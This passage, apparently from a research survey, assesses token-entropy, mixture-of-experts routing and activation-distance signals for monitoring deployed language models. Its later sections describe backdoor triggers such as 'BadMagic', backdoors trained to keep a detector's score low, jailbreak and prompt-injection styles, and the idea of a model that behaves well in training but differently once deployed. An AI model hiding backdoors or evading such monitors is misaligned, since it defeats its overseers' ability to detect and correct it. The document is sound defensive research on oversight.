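D is 0 if the probabilities are the same at both steps and 0.69 if the two steps share no candidate tokens. If the probabilities of three tokens change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, D is 0.25, H is 0.80 and I is 1.05. An answer's instability score is its highest value of I.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues tested six small models on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems and on 7,405 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several passages. The score's AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.64 to 0.71 on GSM8K and 0.57 to 0.68 on HotpotQA, which is better than chance but too weak for acting on single answers.

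Most of this predictive power comes from entropy. On 300 problems, the combined score reached 0.657, compared with 0.650 for maximum entropy alone and 0.511 for the divergence alone, which is close to guessing. Chen, Cheng and colleagues suggest that successive steps often share so few candidates that D stays near its maximum and can't reflect finer differences.

The timing of the peak may be more informative. In 100 answers from Llama 3.2 1B, the model was right 46% of the time when instability peaked in the first quarter of the answer, and 14% of the time when it peaked in the second half. After an early peak, the model still has time to correct its course. However, only 14 answers peaked in the second half, and two of those were correct.

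Some wrong answers show no instability, because the model goes steadily to the wrong conclusion. On ReClor, a set of logic questions, such errors dominated and the signal reversed. The AUROC was 0.054, meaning that correct answers were almost always more unstable than wrong ones. This is an extreme case, since the model got only 2.7% of the questions right, but an operator who had calibrated the signal on GSM8K would have rated the steady wrong answers as the most reliable.

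### Does lower entropy mean a more capable model?

Suppose average entropy falls after an update. It is tempting to conclude that the new model is more capable, and research on reinforcement learning gives some support for this. In the common version for reasoning models, the model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever produced the correct ones. Entropy usually falls as scores rise. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) cites a formula fitted to such runs:

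R = −a · exp(H) + b

R is performance, and a and b are positive constants. R rises as H falls, reaching its maximum of b − a when H is zero.

Training a model to lower its entropy can raise its benchmark scores, even without correct answers to learn from. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) found gains across several model families and benchmarks. In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to be more certain, using one unlabelled problem and ten training steps. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 29.2% to 51.1%.

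That is strong evidence that accuracy can rise as entropy falls, but in the same experiment this held only until about the tenth step. After that, maths scores fell while entropy kept falling. When Gao, Chen and colleagues applied the method to a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, its accuracy dropped from 44.1% to 39.1%. *No Free Lunch* (2025) reports the same rise and decline for several methods that train a model on its own confidence. In an experiment in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), the model ended up producing the same character whatever the prompt, so its output was useless despite being almost completely certain.

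Capability can also improve without a lasting fall in entropy. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) adjusted training to keep entropy near its starting level. The model's accuracy on a hard maths competition kept rising and overtook that of a model whose entropy had collapsed. Across their runs, lower entropy went with higher average scores on a coding benchmark (correlation −0.89) but lower average scores on a test of following instructions (+0.63).

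Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, compared six reinforcement-learning methods on models with 3 and 7 billion weights, and the ranking by entropy did not match the ranking by accuracy. One method drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its 3-billion-weight model ended up scoring 61.0% on a standard maths test, compared with 65.4% for the best method. Each method had only one run per size, so small differences in the ranking mean little. Within each trained model, however, wrong answers had higher entropy than right ones, clearly so in 10 of 12 cases.

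Entropy can separate right from wrong answers within one model and still fail to rank different models, as a decomposition in the same paper makes clear. If p is the share of answers that are correct, average token entropy is

H = p · H(correct) + (1 − p) · H(wrong)

In a hypothetical case, H falls from 0.40 to 0.35 after an update. Each of the last three rows of this table would produce that fall:

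| | Share correct | H(correct) | H(wrong) | Average H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 50% | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| More answers are correct | 75% | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Every answer is more certain | 50% | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Fewer answers are correct, and all are more certain | 25% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

An operator who sees only the last column can't tell which of these happened. Finding out means grading some answers from the new version.

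### A new version needs a new calibration

The same problem affects Entropy Sentinel, because its predictor learns how entropy relates to accuracy for one version of one model. Suppose an update doubled every score the model gives to its candidate tokens. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would become about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and entropy would drop from 0.80 to 0.35. The candidates would stay in the same order, so at temperature 0 the model would give the same answers as before. A predictor trained on the old version would probably still estimate higher accuracy.

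Real post-training has a similar effect. Jin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised the probabilities the model gave to both its correct and incorrect answers and narrowed the gap between them. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question and measured confidence by how much the answers agreed in meaning. Base models, which have had only pre-training, were well calibrated by this measure, but instruction-tuning with reinforcement learning systematically broke the calibration. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 had already recorded worse calibration after instruction-tuning, as *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) points out.

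*The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to find the opposite. It measures how growth in a model's certainty about its final answer, as it reasons, correlates with growth in the probability of the correct answer. On GSM8K, the correlation was −0.32 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.76 for the instruction-tuned one, so post-training strengthened the link.

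The findings are compatible, because a model can get better at moving towards the right answer while becoming overconfident overall. Both imply that a calibration made on one version may be badly wrong for the next. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro recommend retraining the predictor whenever the serving configuration changes, since even a new prompt or answer format can shift entropy with no change in capability. Retraining requires graded answers, so the estimate is least trustworthy just after an update, when the operator most wants it.

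### Why a new skill can go unnoticed

Even a perfectly calibrated monitor can't estimate a model's hacking skill from live traffic if no user asks for hacking. If users do ask, an operator could track those requests separately and watch for a rise in estimated success. This is probably the best use of the method for dangerous capabilities, but suitable training data would be scarce. Before the model acquires the skill, nearly all the graded examples are failures, and Memoli Buffa and Del Corro found that predictors trained only on very hard problems did worst. Predictors trained on two hard sets, on which the models averaged 14% accuracy, had a median error of 26 points, compared with 9 for those trained on the pair that combined easy and hard problems. A predictor trained on few successful hacking attempts would probably underestimate the first real successes.

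The link between certainty and correctness can also disappear on tasks that are too hard for the model. In Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues' tests, the correlation for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 3B was 0.74 on GSM8K but 0.01 on harder competition problems, while the 14B version kept a correlation of 0.73 on the harder set. An operator watching for a new skill would be relying on the signal for tasks that are hard for the model, where the smaller model showed almost no correlation. To recalibrate the signal for hacking tasks, the operator would have to grade the model's attempts at them, which is already a capability evaluation.

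## Routing statistics in mixture-of-experts models

Token entropy comes from the last step of a model's computation. Mixture-of-experts models also provide statistics from intermediate layers, many of which have a router that sends each token to only a few experts. An operator with access to the weights can log the router's choices. These logs could provide an alarm with little extra computation if a model used different experts for dangerous requests, or if its choice of experts shifted whenever its behaviour did.

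Mixture-of-experts models are common enough for their routing statistics to matter. Li and Wicker (2026) note in *Variational Routing* that every non-proprietary model in the top fifty of LMArena, a public ranking based on people's votes, used this design when they wrote the paper.

### How a router chooses experts

Each router holds one vector per expert, learned in training. It handles a token in three steps:

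1. It multiplies the token's activation by each expert's vector, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The total is that expert's score.
2. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. With N experts and scores s₁, …, s_N, expert i gets the weight wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_N)).
3. It keeps the k largest weights and drops the others. Many models then rescale the remaining weights so that they add up to 1 again. The layer's output is the sum of the chosen experts' outputs, each multiplied by its weight.

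Suppose a layer has four experts, with scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0 for some token. The weights are 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04. If k = 2, the token goes to the first two experts, with rescaled weights of 0.88 and 0.12.

The routing entropy of this token is the entropy of the weights from step 2. Dividing by ln N, the largest value it can take, makes layers with different numbers of experts comparable:

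H = −(w₁ ln w₁ + … + w_N ln w_N) / ln N

This normalised entropy is 0 if one expert gets all the weight and 1 if all experts get equal weight. In the example it is 0.67 / 1.39, or 0.48.

Researchers also apply the formula to whole datasets, where it instead measures how evenly the work is spread over the experts. We can call the result load entropy. *MoRE* (2026) counts the tokens that each expert receives and uses each expert's share of the total in place of its weight. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) does much the same for all the tokens of one language, but doesn't divide by ln N.

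The two can differ completely. Take four experts, k = 1 and four tokens:

| Weights for each token | Experts chosen | Routing entropy per token | Load entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | A different one for each token | 0.12 | 1 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | The same one every time | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.28, 0.24, 0.24, 0.24 | A different one for each token | 0.998 | 1 |
| 0.28, 0.24, 0.24, 0.24 | The same one every time | 0.998 | 0 |

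In the first row, the router strongly favors one expert for each token, but the tokens are spread equally across all experts. In the last row, the router gives the experts almost equal probabilities, yet one expert receives every token. "Routing entropy rose" is therefore ambiguous unless we know whether it refers to the router's probabilities for each token or the distribution of tokens across experts.

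Developers often train models with a penalty for uneven load so that no expert goes unused. High load entropy may then reflect only this penalty. Neither entropy depends on which experts the router chose, so both would stay the same if experts 1 and 3 swapped routing weights for every token.

### Spotting unfamiliar inputs

A router might spread its weight more evenly when an input is unlike its training data. Li (2025), in *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, tested this by fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite 3.1 on elementary science questions, then checking whether routing entropy could separate those questions from medical exam questions.

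Plain routing entropy had an AUROC of 0.679, lower than the 0.762 for token entropy on the same task. An operator who already logs token entropy would probably gain little from adding plain routing entropy.

Li got better results by measuring how stable the router's scores were. One method randomly switched off about 5% of the router, repeated the routing 35 times and recorded how much the scores varied. This variance reached an AUROC of 0.786. The best method trained a small extra network to estimate the variance from the token, and reached 0.844.

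Entropy and variance measure different kinds of uncertainty. A router that consistently splits its weight between two suitable experts has high entropy and low variance. A router can also strongly favour one expert when a small disturbance would change that preference, which gives low entropy and high variance. The second case seems more likely for an input unlike the training data.

Li and Wicker extended the comparison to four sets of questions, again using Granite fine-tuned on elementary science:

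| Questions to detect | AUROC, plain routing entropy | AUROC, best variance signal |
|---|---|---|
| Easier school science | 0.612 | 0.609 |
| Harder school science | 0.633 | 0.709 |
| Medicine | 0.679 | 0.844 |
| Law | 0.683 | 0.834 |
| Average | 0.652 | 0.749 |

The variance signal helped a lot on medicine and law, somewhat on harder school science and not at all on easier school science. Another method trained the router to adjust its temperature for each token. The routing entropy of that modified router scored 0.743 on average, nearly as good as the variance signal. These additions add only about 1% more computation, but the operator has to retrain the router to get them.

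"Unfamiliar" in these experiments also means only that a request differed from the one kind of question the model had just been fine-tuned on, whereas a general-purpose assistant routinely answers medical and legal questions. Neither study tested whether unfamiliar requests were more dangerous.

### Routing entropy and false answers

Plain routing entropy does worse still at detecting hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano tested it in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026), using two open models' answers to five sets of questions. Its average AUROC was 0.565 for OLMoE, a small research model, and 0.327 for Google's Gemma 4. On Gemma, hallucinated answers usually had lower routing entropy than correct ones, the opposite of the expected pattern.

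Fonseca and colleagues also measured how widely each answer's tokens were spread over the experts, which is closer to load entropy. Three such measures scored between 0.78 and 0.88 on Gemma but 0.60 to 0.69 on OLMoE. Longer answers have more chances to use different experts, so answer length may explain part of these results.

A classifier that combined all their signals did much better, averaging 0.88 on OLMoE and 0.91 on Gemma, but it requires work beyond normal serving. Fonseca and colleagues trained it on answers labelled by another language model, and extracting all the signals made generation use about 2.5 times the computing resources. HaluNet, a less resource-intensive detector that doesn't use routing, scored 0.85 and 0.90 in the same comparison, so most of the information about hallucinations seems to be available elsewhere in the model.

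### Safety routing drift

Routing can also be compared between two versions of a model, which has a more direct link to danger. Earlier research had found that harmful requests consistently activate certain experts, and that a model's refusals depend on those experts. In *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) suspected that fine-tuning makes models less safe partly by sending harmful requests to other experts.

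To measure this, they give the same harmful prompt to the original model and the fine-tuned one, and record the routing weights at the prompt's last token. If the original weights are p₁, …, p_N and the new ones are q₁, …, q_N, the safety routing drift is

d = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + … + p_N ln(p_N/q_N)

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the old routing to the new. It is 0 if the routing has not changed, and it grows when the new router gives little weight to experts that the old one favoured.

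Unlike entropy, drift depends on which experts gained and lost routing weight. If the weights change from 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, the normalised entropy stays at 0.68, but the drift is 1.17.

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned three models (OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite), once on 5,500 ordinary instructions and answers and once on 5,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 500 harmful examples. During training they tracked the drift and each model's harmfulness, which they defined as the share of its responses to harmful prompts that a safety classifier judged unsafe.

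Drift and harmfulness were strongly correlated in all three models. Both rose after ordinary fine-tuning, but much more after fine-tuning on harmful examples. An alarm after ordinary fine-tuning would therefore be partly correct, since the model had become somewhat less safe.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because Kim and colleagues measured it over the course of training. Anything that keeps growing over that period, such as how far the weights have moved, would also correlate with harmfulness.

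Their second experiment, which added a penalty for safety routing drift to the fine-tuning itself, is more convincing. On the mixture with harmful examples, the penalty cut the share of unsafe responses from 62% to 5% in OLMoE, from 49% to 0% in Qwen and from 70% to 1% in DeepSeek. The models still learned to summarise dialogues about as well as they did without it. Keeping the old routing evidently helps to preserve refusals. However, the penalty also restrains changes in earlier layers, because the weights a router assigns depend on the activations that reach it, and some of the benefit may come from that.

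Operators can use safety routing drift as a fixed-prompt test, like the tests that compare token probabilities. It requires the old model's routing weights on a set of harmful prompts, but no answers from the new model. An operator with those prompts could also grade the new model's answers to them, as Kim and colleagues did to measure harmfulness, which takes a little more work but measures the behaviour directly.

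### Changing behaviour without changing the routing

Safety training can cause large routing drift while making a model safer, so the size of the drift does not measure danger. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used two methods to train OLMoE to resist three kinds of jailbreak.

Safety fine-tuning ordinarily trains all the weights on refusals. RASA first finds the experts that successful jailbreaks activate more often than plain versions of the same requests do. It trains only those experts, about 10–15% of each layer, while holding the router fixed. It then holds the experts fixed and trains the router to treat a jailbreak like the plain request.

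Liang and colleagues also took each trained model and forced it to process the jailbreak prompts with the original model's routing:

| | Original model | All weights fine-tuned | RASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks handled safely | 10–47% | 99–100% | 100% |
| Routing change on jailbreak prompts (KL divergence) | None | 0.022–0.054 | 0.004–0.006 |
| Jailbreaks handled safely with the original routing | Same as above | 54–61% | 94–96% |

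Full fine-tuning and RASA both made the model almost perfectly safe on these tests, but RASA changed the routing only a fifth to a ninth as much. Restoring the original routing undid much of the improvement from full fine-tuning but hardly affected the improvement from RASA. So full fine-tuning had worked partly by sending jailbreaks to different experts, while RASA had mostly changed what the experts do. In another test, copying only the retrained experts into the original model raised the share of safe responses from 10% to 74%.

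The results also show that an operator cannot tell from the size of the drift alone whether an update has weakened or strengthened a model's refusals. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, more drift went with more harm, but here the model with the larger routing change had become far safer than the original.

*RASET* (2026) finds that safety behaviour can change while routing stays nearly the same, because routers choose experts mainly by topic and not by whether the request is harmful. A small routing change therefore doesn't rule out a change in safety behaviour.

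This is unsurprising given how a router works. In OLMoE, each activation is a list of 2,048 numbers, and the router compares it with 64 expert vectors. The router's scores therefore depend on at most 64 of the 2,048 independent directions in which an activation can change. Changes in the other directions don't affect routing in that layer, though they still reach the experts. The router also determines only which experts run, so retraining an expert can change its output for the same tokens.

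Changes in routing sometimes accompany changes in performance. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that when developers fine-tune a model on one subject after another, the router starts sending generic tokens to specialised experts, and the model gets worse at the earlier subject.

Yet a large change in routing entropy can also leave performance about where it was. Hussamuddin and Fayyaz (2026), in *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts*, built a classifier with seven experts that identifies emotions from text, speech and body movement. When they changed how it combined the three kinds of input, its average routing entropy per input rose from 0.241 to 0.537. The effective number of experts it used on each input rose from 1.9 to 3.3. (This number is the exponential of the entropy before normalising,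 so it is 2 when two experts share the weight equally.)

Accuracy was 66.5% before and 67.8% after. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 4.7 points to a gain of 7.3, so there may have been a modest improvement. Hussamuddin and Fayyaz measured routing in three runs of the first version, and the run that used the fewest experts was the most accurate of the three. The model is a small classifier trained on fewer than 4,000 examples, without any penalty for uneven load, and large language models may behave differently. Still, these results are a reason not to treat higher routing entropy as a sign of a better model.

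### Routing mostly follows the topic

The clearest positive result is that routing depends on what a text is about. *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Avinash, 2026) tested OLMoE on 80 prompts, split equally between code, maths, stories and factual questions. For each prompt, the paper recorded the share of tokens that went to each of the 64 experts in each of 16 layers. These 1,024 numbers are the prompt's routing signature.

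A simple classifier given only the signatures identified the right category 92.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Similarity, where 1 means identical proportions, averaged 0.84 between prompts from the same category and 0.62 between prompts from different categories. The separation was strongest in the deeper layers. Avinash suggests that operators could use such records to notice drift or degradation in deployed models, but he didn't test this, and results from one model and 80 prompts are limited evidence for it.

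Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, seem to contradict him. They gave three models, including OLMoE, multiple-choice exam questions from nine broad subjects and listed the experts with the highest average weight in each subject. The lists for two subjects had an average overlap of about 0.87 (the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on either). For lists of eight experts, this means that two subjects usually shared seven or all eight. Wang and colleagues call the shared experts a "standing committee" and find that they handle grammar and the structure of reasoning, while less-used experts supply knowledge of particular subjects.

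Avinash used every expert and every token, and his categories, such as stories and programs, differ in form as well as subject. Wang and colleagues compared the most-used experts, normally at the last token of the question. Multiple-choice questions tend to end the same way whatever the subject, which probably made their routing look more alike. The full signature can reveal the topic even if the most-used experts hardly change.

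Individual experts are much harder to interpret. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into simpler features that usually correspond to something recognisable. For each expert in one deep layer of OLMoE and one deep layer of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, they took the 20 features that best predicted its use and assigned each feature to one of about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's features fell into about 11 groups on average, compared with one group for an expert with a single speciality and about 17 if features were assigned at random.

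One expert handled both instructions to the C and C++ compilers and text about spices and herbs. Another combined medical conditions with electronic components. Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why training might produce such mixtures:

- Subjects that rarely appear together can share an expert with little interference.
- The penalty for uneven load applies to each batch of training text. If a batch covers only a few subjects, the router has to spread each of them over many experts to keep the load even.

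They also sent about 10 million tokens from 16 sources, including GitHub, ArXiv and PubMed, through gpt-oss-20b. Most experts received tokens from each source roughly in proportion to its share of the whole collection, so the dependence of routing on topic is spread thinly over many experts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which experts serve several subjects but routers tend to send each expert the subjects for which it has the most specialised neurons.

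An operator who sees one expert become busier can't tell whether users are asking more about C++ or about cooking. The pattern across all the experts is more informative. Routing entropy reduces that pattern to a single number, which discards most of the information useful for identifying topics.

### Reading a shift in routing

If the load on the experts changes in live traffic while the weights, prompt and software stay the same, the inputs must have changed, because the router is a fixed calculation. The change is most likely in their topic, language or format, and the cause might be a wave of hacking requests or the start of the school term. A classifier trained on routing signatures could perhaps tell these causes apart, but the operator also has the text of the requests, and classifying that directly is probably easier and more accurate.

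If routing changes on fixed prompts, something in the system has changed, though small changes can be noise. Li and Wicker added random noise to the inputs of a Qwen model and compared the experts it chose before and after, using the same overlap measure as Wang and colleagues. The overlap was 0.94 for the weakest noise and 0.53 for noise ten times as strong. They note that routing is also sensitive to numerical precision, so quantizing a model or replacing its kernels could plausibly move some tokens to new experts. Before treating any shift as a sign of retraining, an operator would need to rerun the unchanged model under normal serving conditions to learn how much its routing varies.

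A routing shift on harmful prompts well above this noise is a good reason to test the model's refusals. Such shifts may be most useful for choosing which of many fine-tuned versions to test first, since Kim and colleagues found the largest drift in models trained on harmful examples. The operator still needs to test a model whose routing hasn't shifted, because its experts may have changed while the router kept choosing the same ones. Measuring distances between activations avoids part of this problem, because it can detect changes in directions that the router ignores.

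## Flagging unusual requests from activation norms and distances

A router responds to only some of the directions in which an activation can change. An operator can cover all of them by reading the activations directly, but each activation is a list of thousands of numbers, so a monitor needs a summary. The simplest is the norm, which is the activation's length as a vector.

The norm measures an activation's length but not its direction. For example, the two-entry activation (3, 4) has a norm of √(3² + 4²) = 5, as do (4, 3), (5, 0) and (−3, −4), which points the opposite way from (3, 4). A request could therefore give an activation an entirely new direction without changing its norm. This is a serious gap because most language models rescale each activation to a standard length before the next layer uses it, so much of the information is in the direction.

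A few very large entries can also hide changes in the others. If one entry is 1,000 and the others together have a norm of 30, the overall norm is 1,000.4. Doubling all the others raises it only to 1,001.8. Language models produce such large entries on certain tokens, which is why Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) measured norms at only one token per request in *Watch the Weights*.

### Mahalanobis distance

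A better summary compares an activation with what is normal for the model. Suppose activations from ordinary requests average (3, 4), with a standard deviation of 1 in the first entry and 0.1 in the second. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a new activation is from that average, counting each step in standard deviations:

| Activation | Norm | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5.0 | 0 |
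| (5, 4) | 6.4 | 2 |
| (4, 3) | 5.0 | 10 |

A monitor that used the norm would flag (5, 4), which is only two standard deviations from the average, and miss (4, 3), whose second entry is ten standard deviations away.

The full formula also accounts for entries that vary together:

d(a) = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

Here μ is the average activation, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and how each pair of entries varies together. Suppose two entries each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. The distance is about 1.0 when both are 1 above average, but about 4.5 when one is 1 above and the other is 1 below, even though neither entry is unusual on its own.

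An operator can estimate μ and Σ from ordinary requests, without any examples of attacks. But each Llama 3 8B activation has 4,096 entries, so Σ contains about 8.4 million separate numbers, far too many to estimate reliably from a few hundred requests. Practical versions ignore the correlations between entries or keep only a few directions.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Measuring distance from normal helps with safety only if dangerous behaviour comes from unusual processing. Paul Christiano developed this idea in the Alignment Research Center's 2022 *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to reveal what it knows.

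Christiano's example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. Usually it predicts that the diamond will stay on camera because the diamond will stay in the vault. If a robber swaps in a perfect fake between two frames, the prediction looks the same, but the reason is different. Mechanistic anomaly detection starts with a trusted set of cases in which the diamond really stayed, identifies the normal reason for the prediction, and flags any new case in which that reason doesn't apply.

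Christiano hoped this might catch a model that behaves well in training only to serve some other goal, and then behaves differently once deployed. He also distinguished it from looking for strange inputs, since a model might process an ordinary input abnormally or a strange one normally.

However, ARC had no adequate definition of a "reason" in this sense, and thought there was a good chance that finding the reasons behind a real model's behaviour would be impossible. Distance detectors use a much cruder substitute and treat a request as normal if its activations are close to those of trusted requests. A strange input will often fail that test even when the model handles it in the usual way.

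Christiano proposed backdoors as a test case. A backdoor is a dormant behaviour that an attacker plants in a model, with a secret trigger such as a nonsense word. He expected recognising a triggered request when it arrives to be far easier than finding out beforehand whether a model has a backdoor. Even a perfect detector of triggered requests would give no warning of a dormant behaviour until someone triggered it.

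### A test on "quirky" models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) of EleutherAI tested the idea in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions about arithmetic, city populations, the sentiment of texts and other subjects. Each prompt named a character. The models learned to answer correctly for Alice and characters like her, and to use a faulty rule of thumb for Bob and characters like him. The detector had to identify the Bob prompts using the model's internal activity.

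The researchers gave the detectors a trusted set of Alice prompts from the easiest quarter of the questions, then tested them on Alice and Bob prompts from the hardest quarter, using names that did not appear in the trusted set. This setup resembles the position of a supervisor who can check a model's work only on easy cases.

| Detector | Data available to it | AUROC, Mistral | AUROC, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
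| Best offline detector | Trusted set and unlabelled test prompts | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Best online detector | Trusted set only | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| Plain Mahalanobis distance | Trusted set only | 0.816 | 0.741 |

The best offline detector combines Mahalanobis distance with distance along the direction in which the test prompts vary most compared with the trusted set. An operator can use it in deployment only after collecting traffic that contains the misbehaviour. Catching a new misbehaviour the first time it appears requires an online detector, and those scored lower.

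The detectors' scores also varied widely between tasks. On the five kinds of arithmetic, they averaged between 0.86 and 0.97 on both models. On the other five tasks, their averages on Llama ranged from 0.42 to 0.53, which is no better than guessing. Llama had never properly learned to treat Bob differently on three of those tasks, so the detectors had little to find. But it had learned to do so on city populations and sentiment, where the detectors still averaged only 0.49 and 0.53. On Mistral, they averaged 0.91 on the same population questions, so success on one model is weak evidence that a detector will work on another.

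Earlier results on these datasets looked better partly because every normal prompt contained the name "Alice" and every anomalous one the name "Bob". A detector could score well just by detecting that "Alice" was missing. When Johnston and colleagues introduced 16 names of each type, Mahalanobis distance improved on only one task and often did much worse. An operator could make the same mistake by testing a detector on attacks that all share a superficial feature.

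Running several distance measures at once would probably add little. Across tasks and layers, the scores for Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those for a detector that compares each activation with its nearest neighbours. Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may be useful where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes use probably needs better detectors and tests.

### Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting

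A more recent detector measures what each layer adds to an activation. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, expect the activation to change smoothly from layer to layer on an ordinary request, and to jump when something diverts the model. They compared 16 candidate signals on Llama 3 8B, norms among them, and the difference between successive layers best separated triggered requests from clean ones. Their method works as follows:

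1. Take the activation h_ℓ of the request's last token after each layer ℓ, and subtract it from the next one: δ_ℓ = h_{ℓ+1} − h_ℓ.
2. Compare each entry of δ_ℓ with its normal average μ_ℓ and standard deviation σ_ℓ, and take the length of the result: s_ℓ = ‖(δ_ℓ − μ_ℓ) / σ_ℓ‖. This is a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between entries.
3. Put the layers on a common scale by subtracting the normal average of s_ℓ and dividing by its standard deviation. The result is z_ℓ.
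4. Combine the layers with a second Mahalanobis distance, D = √((z − z̄)ᵀ P (z − z̄)). Here z lists the scores of all the layers, z̄ is its normal average, and P is the inverse of the covariance matrix between layers.
5. Raise an alarm if D is above a threshold τ, and return a fixed refusal instead of an answer.

The normal values come from 200 clean requests. The models have only 28 to 48 layers, so the matrix in step 4 is small enough to estimate from those requests, with a standard correction for noise. To set the threshold τ, Min and colleagues score each request using a version of step 4 fitted to the other 199, then choose τ so that 10% of the scores exceed it.

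All of this happens before the model writes its first token and requires very little arithmetic. The monitored models ran within 0.1% of their normal speed.

#### Backdoors

Min and colleagues trained seven kinds of trigger into four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each kind of trigger and each model, they made one version that refuses ordinary requests when triggered and one that replies with insults, which gave 56 compromised models. The triggers included the nonsense word "BadMagic" and the line "Current year: 2024".

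Without a monitor, almost all the triggered requests succeeded. With it, the average success rate fell to 0.7% on Gemma 2 9B, 0.9% on Qwen2.5 7B, 6.8% on Qwen2.5 14B and 9.4% on Llama 3 8B. The detector also flagged 12–16% of clean requests, which would have been refused.

The paper's headline averages for Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3 are lower, at 1.3% and 4.2%, because each excludes one compromised model. On those two models the attack still worked about 77% of the time. Their training had gone wrong, and they sometimes gave the attacker's reply to ordinary requests too. The method assumes that a backdoor stays dormant on the clean requests used for calibration. In these two models it didn't, so the detector learned the misbehaviour as normal and could barely distinguish triggered requests from clean ones.

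Excluding these models makes sense for measuring how well the method finds dormant backdoors. In practice, though, an operator would learn that the assumption had failed only if someone noticed the bad replies, and subtly bad advice might not be as easy to notice as insults. An operator who recorded a baseline after a harmful update would have the same problem.

The backdoors in this test also changed the reply completely, from a normal answer to a refusal or an insult. A backdoor that slightly altered a piece of code might disturb the activations much less.

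#### Jailbreaks and planted instructions

Min and colleagues also applied the method to uncompromised versions of the four models. They tried three kinds of jailbreak and plainly worded harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of requests the detector flagged.

| Request | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to act as an unrestricted AI | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
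| Gibberish added to defeat refusals | 65.5 | 84.5 | 99 | 99 |
| Gentler role-play | 62 | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| Harmful request, plainly worded | 27 | 65 | 61 | 92 |
| Clean request | 13 | 16.5 | 17 | 22 |

On the three smaller models, the detector flagged far fewer plainly worded harmful requests than jailbreaks of the most detectable kind. The gibberish and "unrestricted AI" prompts disturbed the earliest layers most, where models process unusual patterns of tokens, while plain harmful requests mostly affected the middle layers. The jailbreaks' strange wording probably explains much of the difference. The gap was much smaller on Qwen2.5 14B, but that model also had the highest false alarm rate.

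The last test used prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that the model is supposed to process, such as an email. The detector flagged every planted text instruction on all four models, in both emails and questions about computer code. When the planted instructions were malicious code, it caught all of them in emails, but in questions about code it caught between 43% (on Llama 3) and 100% (on Qwen2.5 14B). It also flagged 13–19% of the versions with no planted instructions.

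For these tests, Min and colleagues calibrated the detector on clean emails and clean code questions, because a general set of instructions did not work. An operator would need a separate calibration set for each use of the model, and probably a new one whenever that use changed.

#### Backdoors trained to avoid detection

An attacker who knows the method can train a backdoor to keep D low. Min and colleagues tried this on Llama 3 with three kinds of trigger, penalising high values of D during training. A mild penalty made no difference. Under the strongest penalty, one kind of trigger worked 76.5% of the time, and the other two 16.5% and 4%. Monitoring all the layers helped, since a version that monitored only one layer missed at least 90% of the attacks under the same penalty.

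*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) also notes that attackers can disguise a model's activations. Its method measures how well trusted examples can account for a model's output. This is closer to Christiano's original idea than measuring distance is. The method did significantly better than earlier detectors on several language-model backdoors, including some in models trained to hide them.

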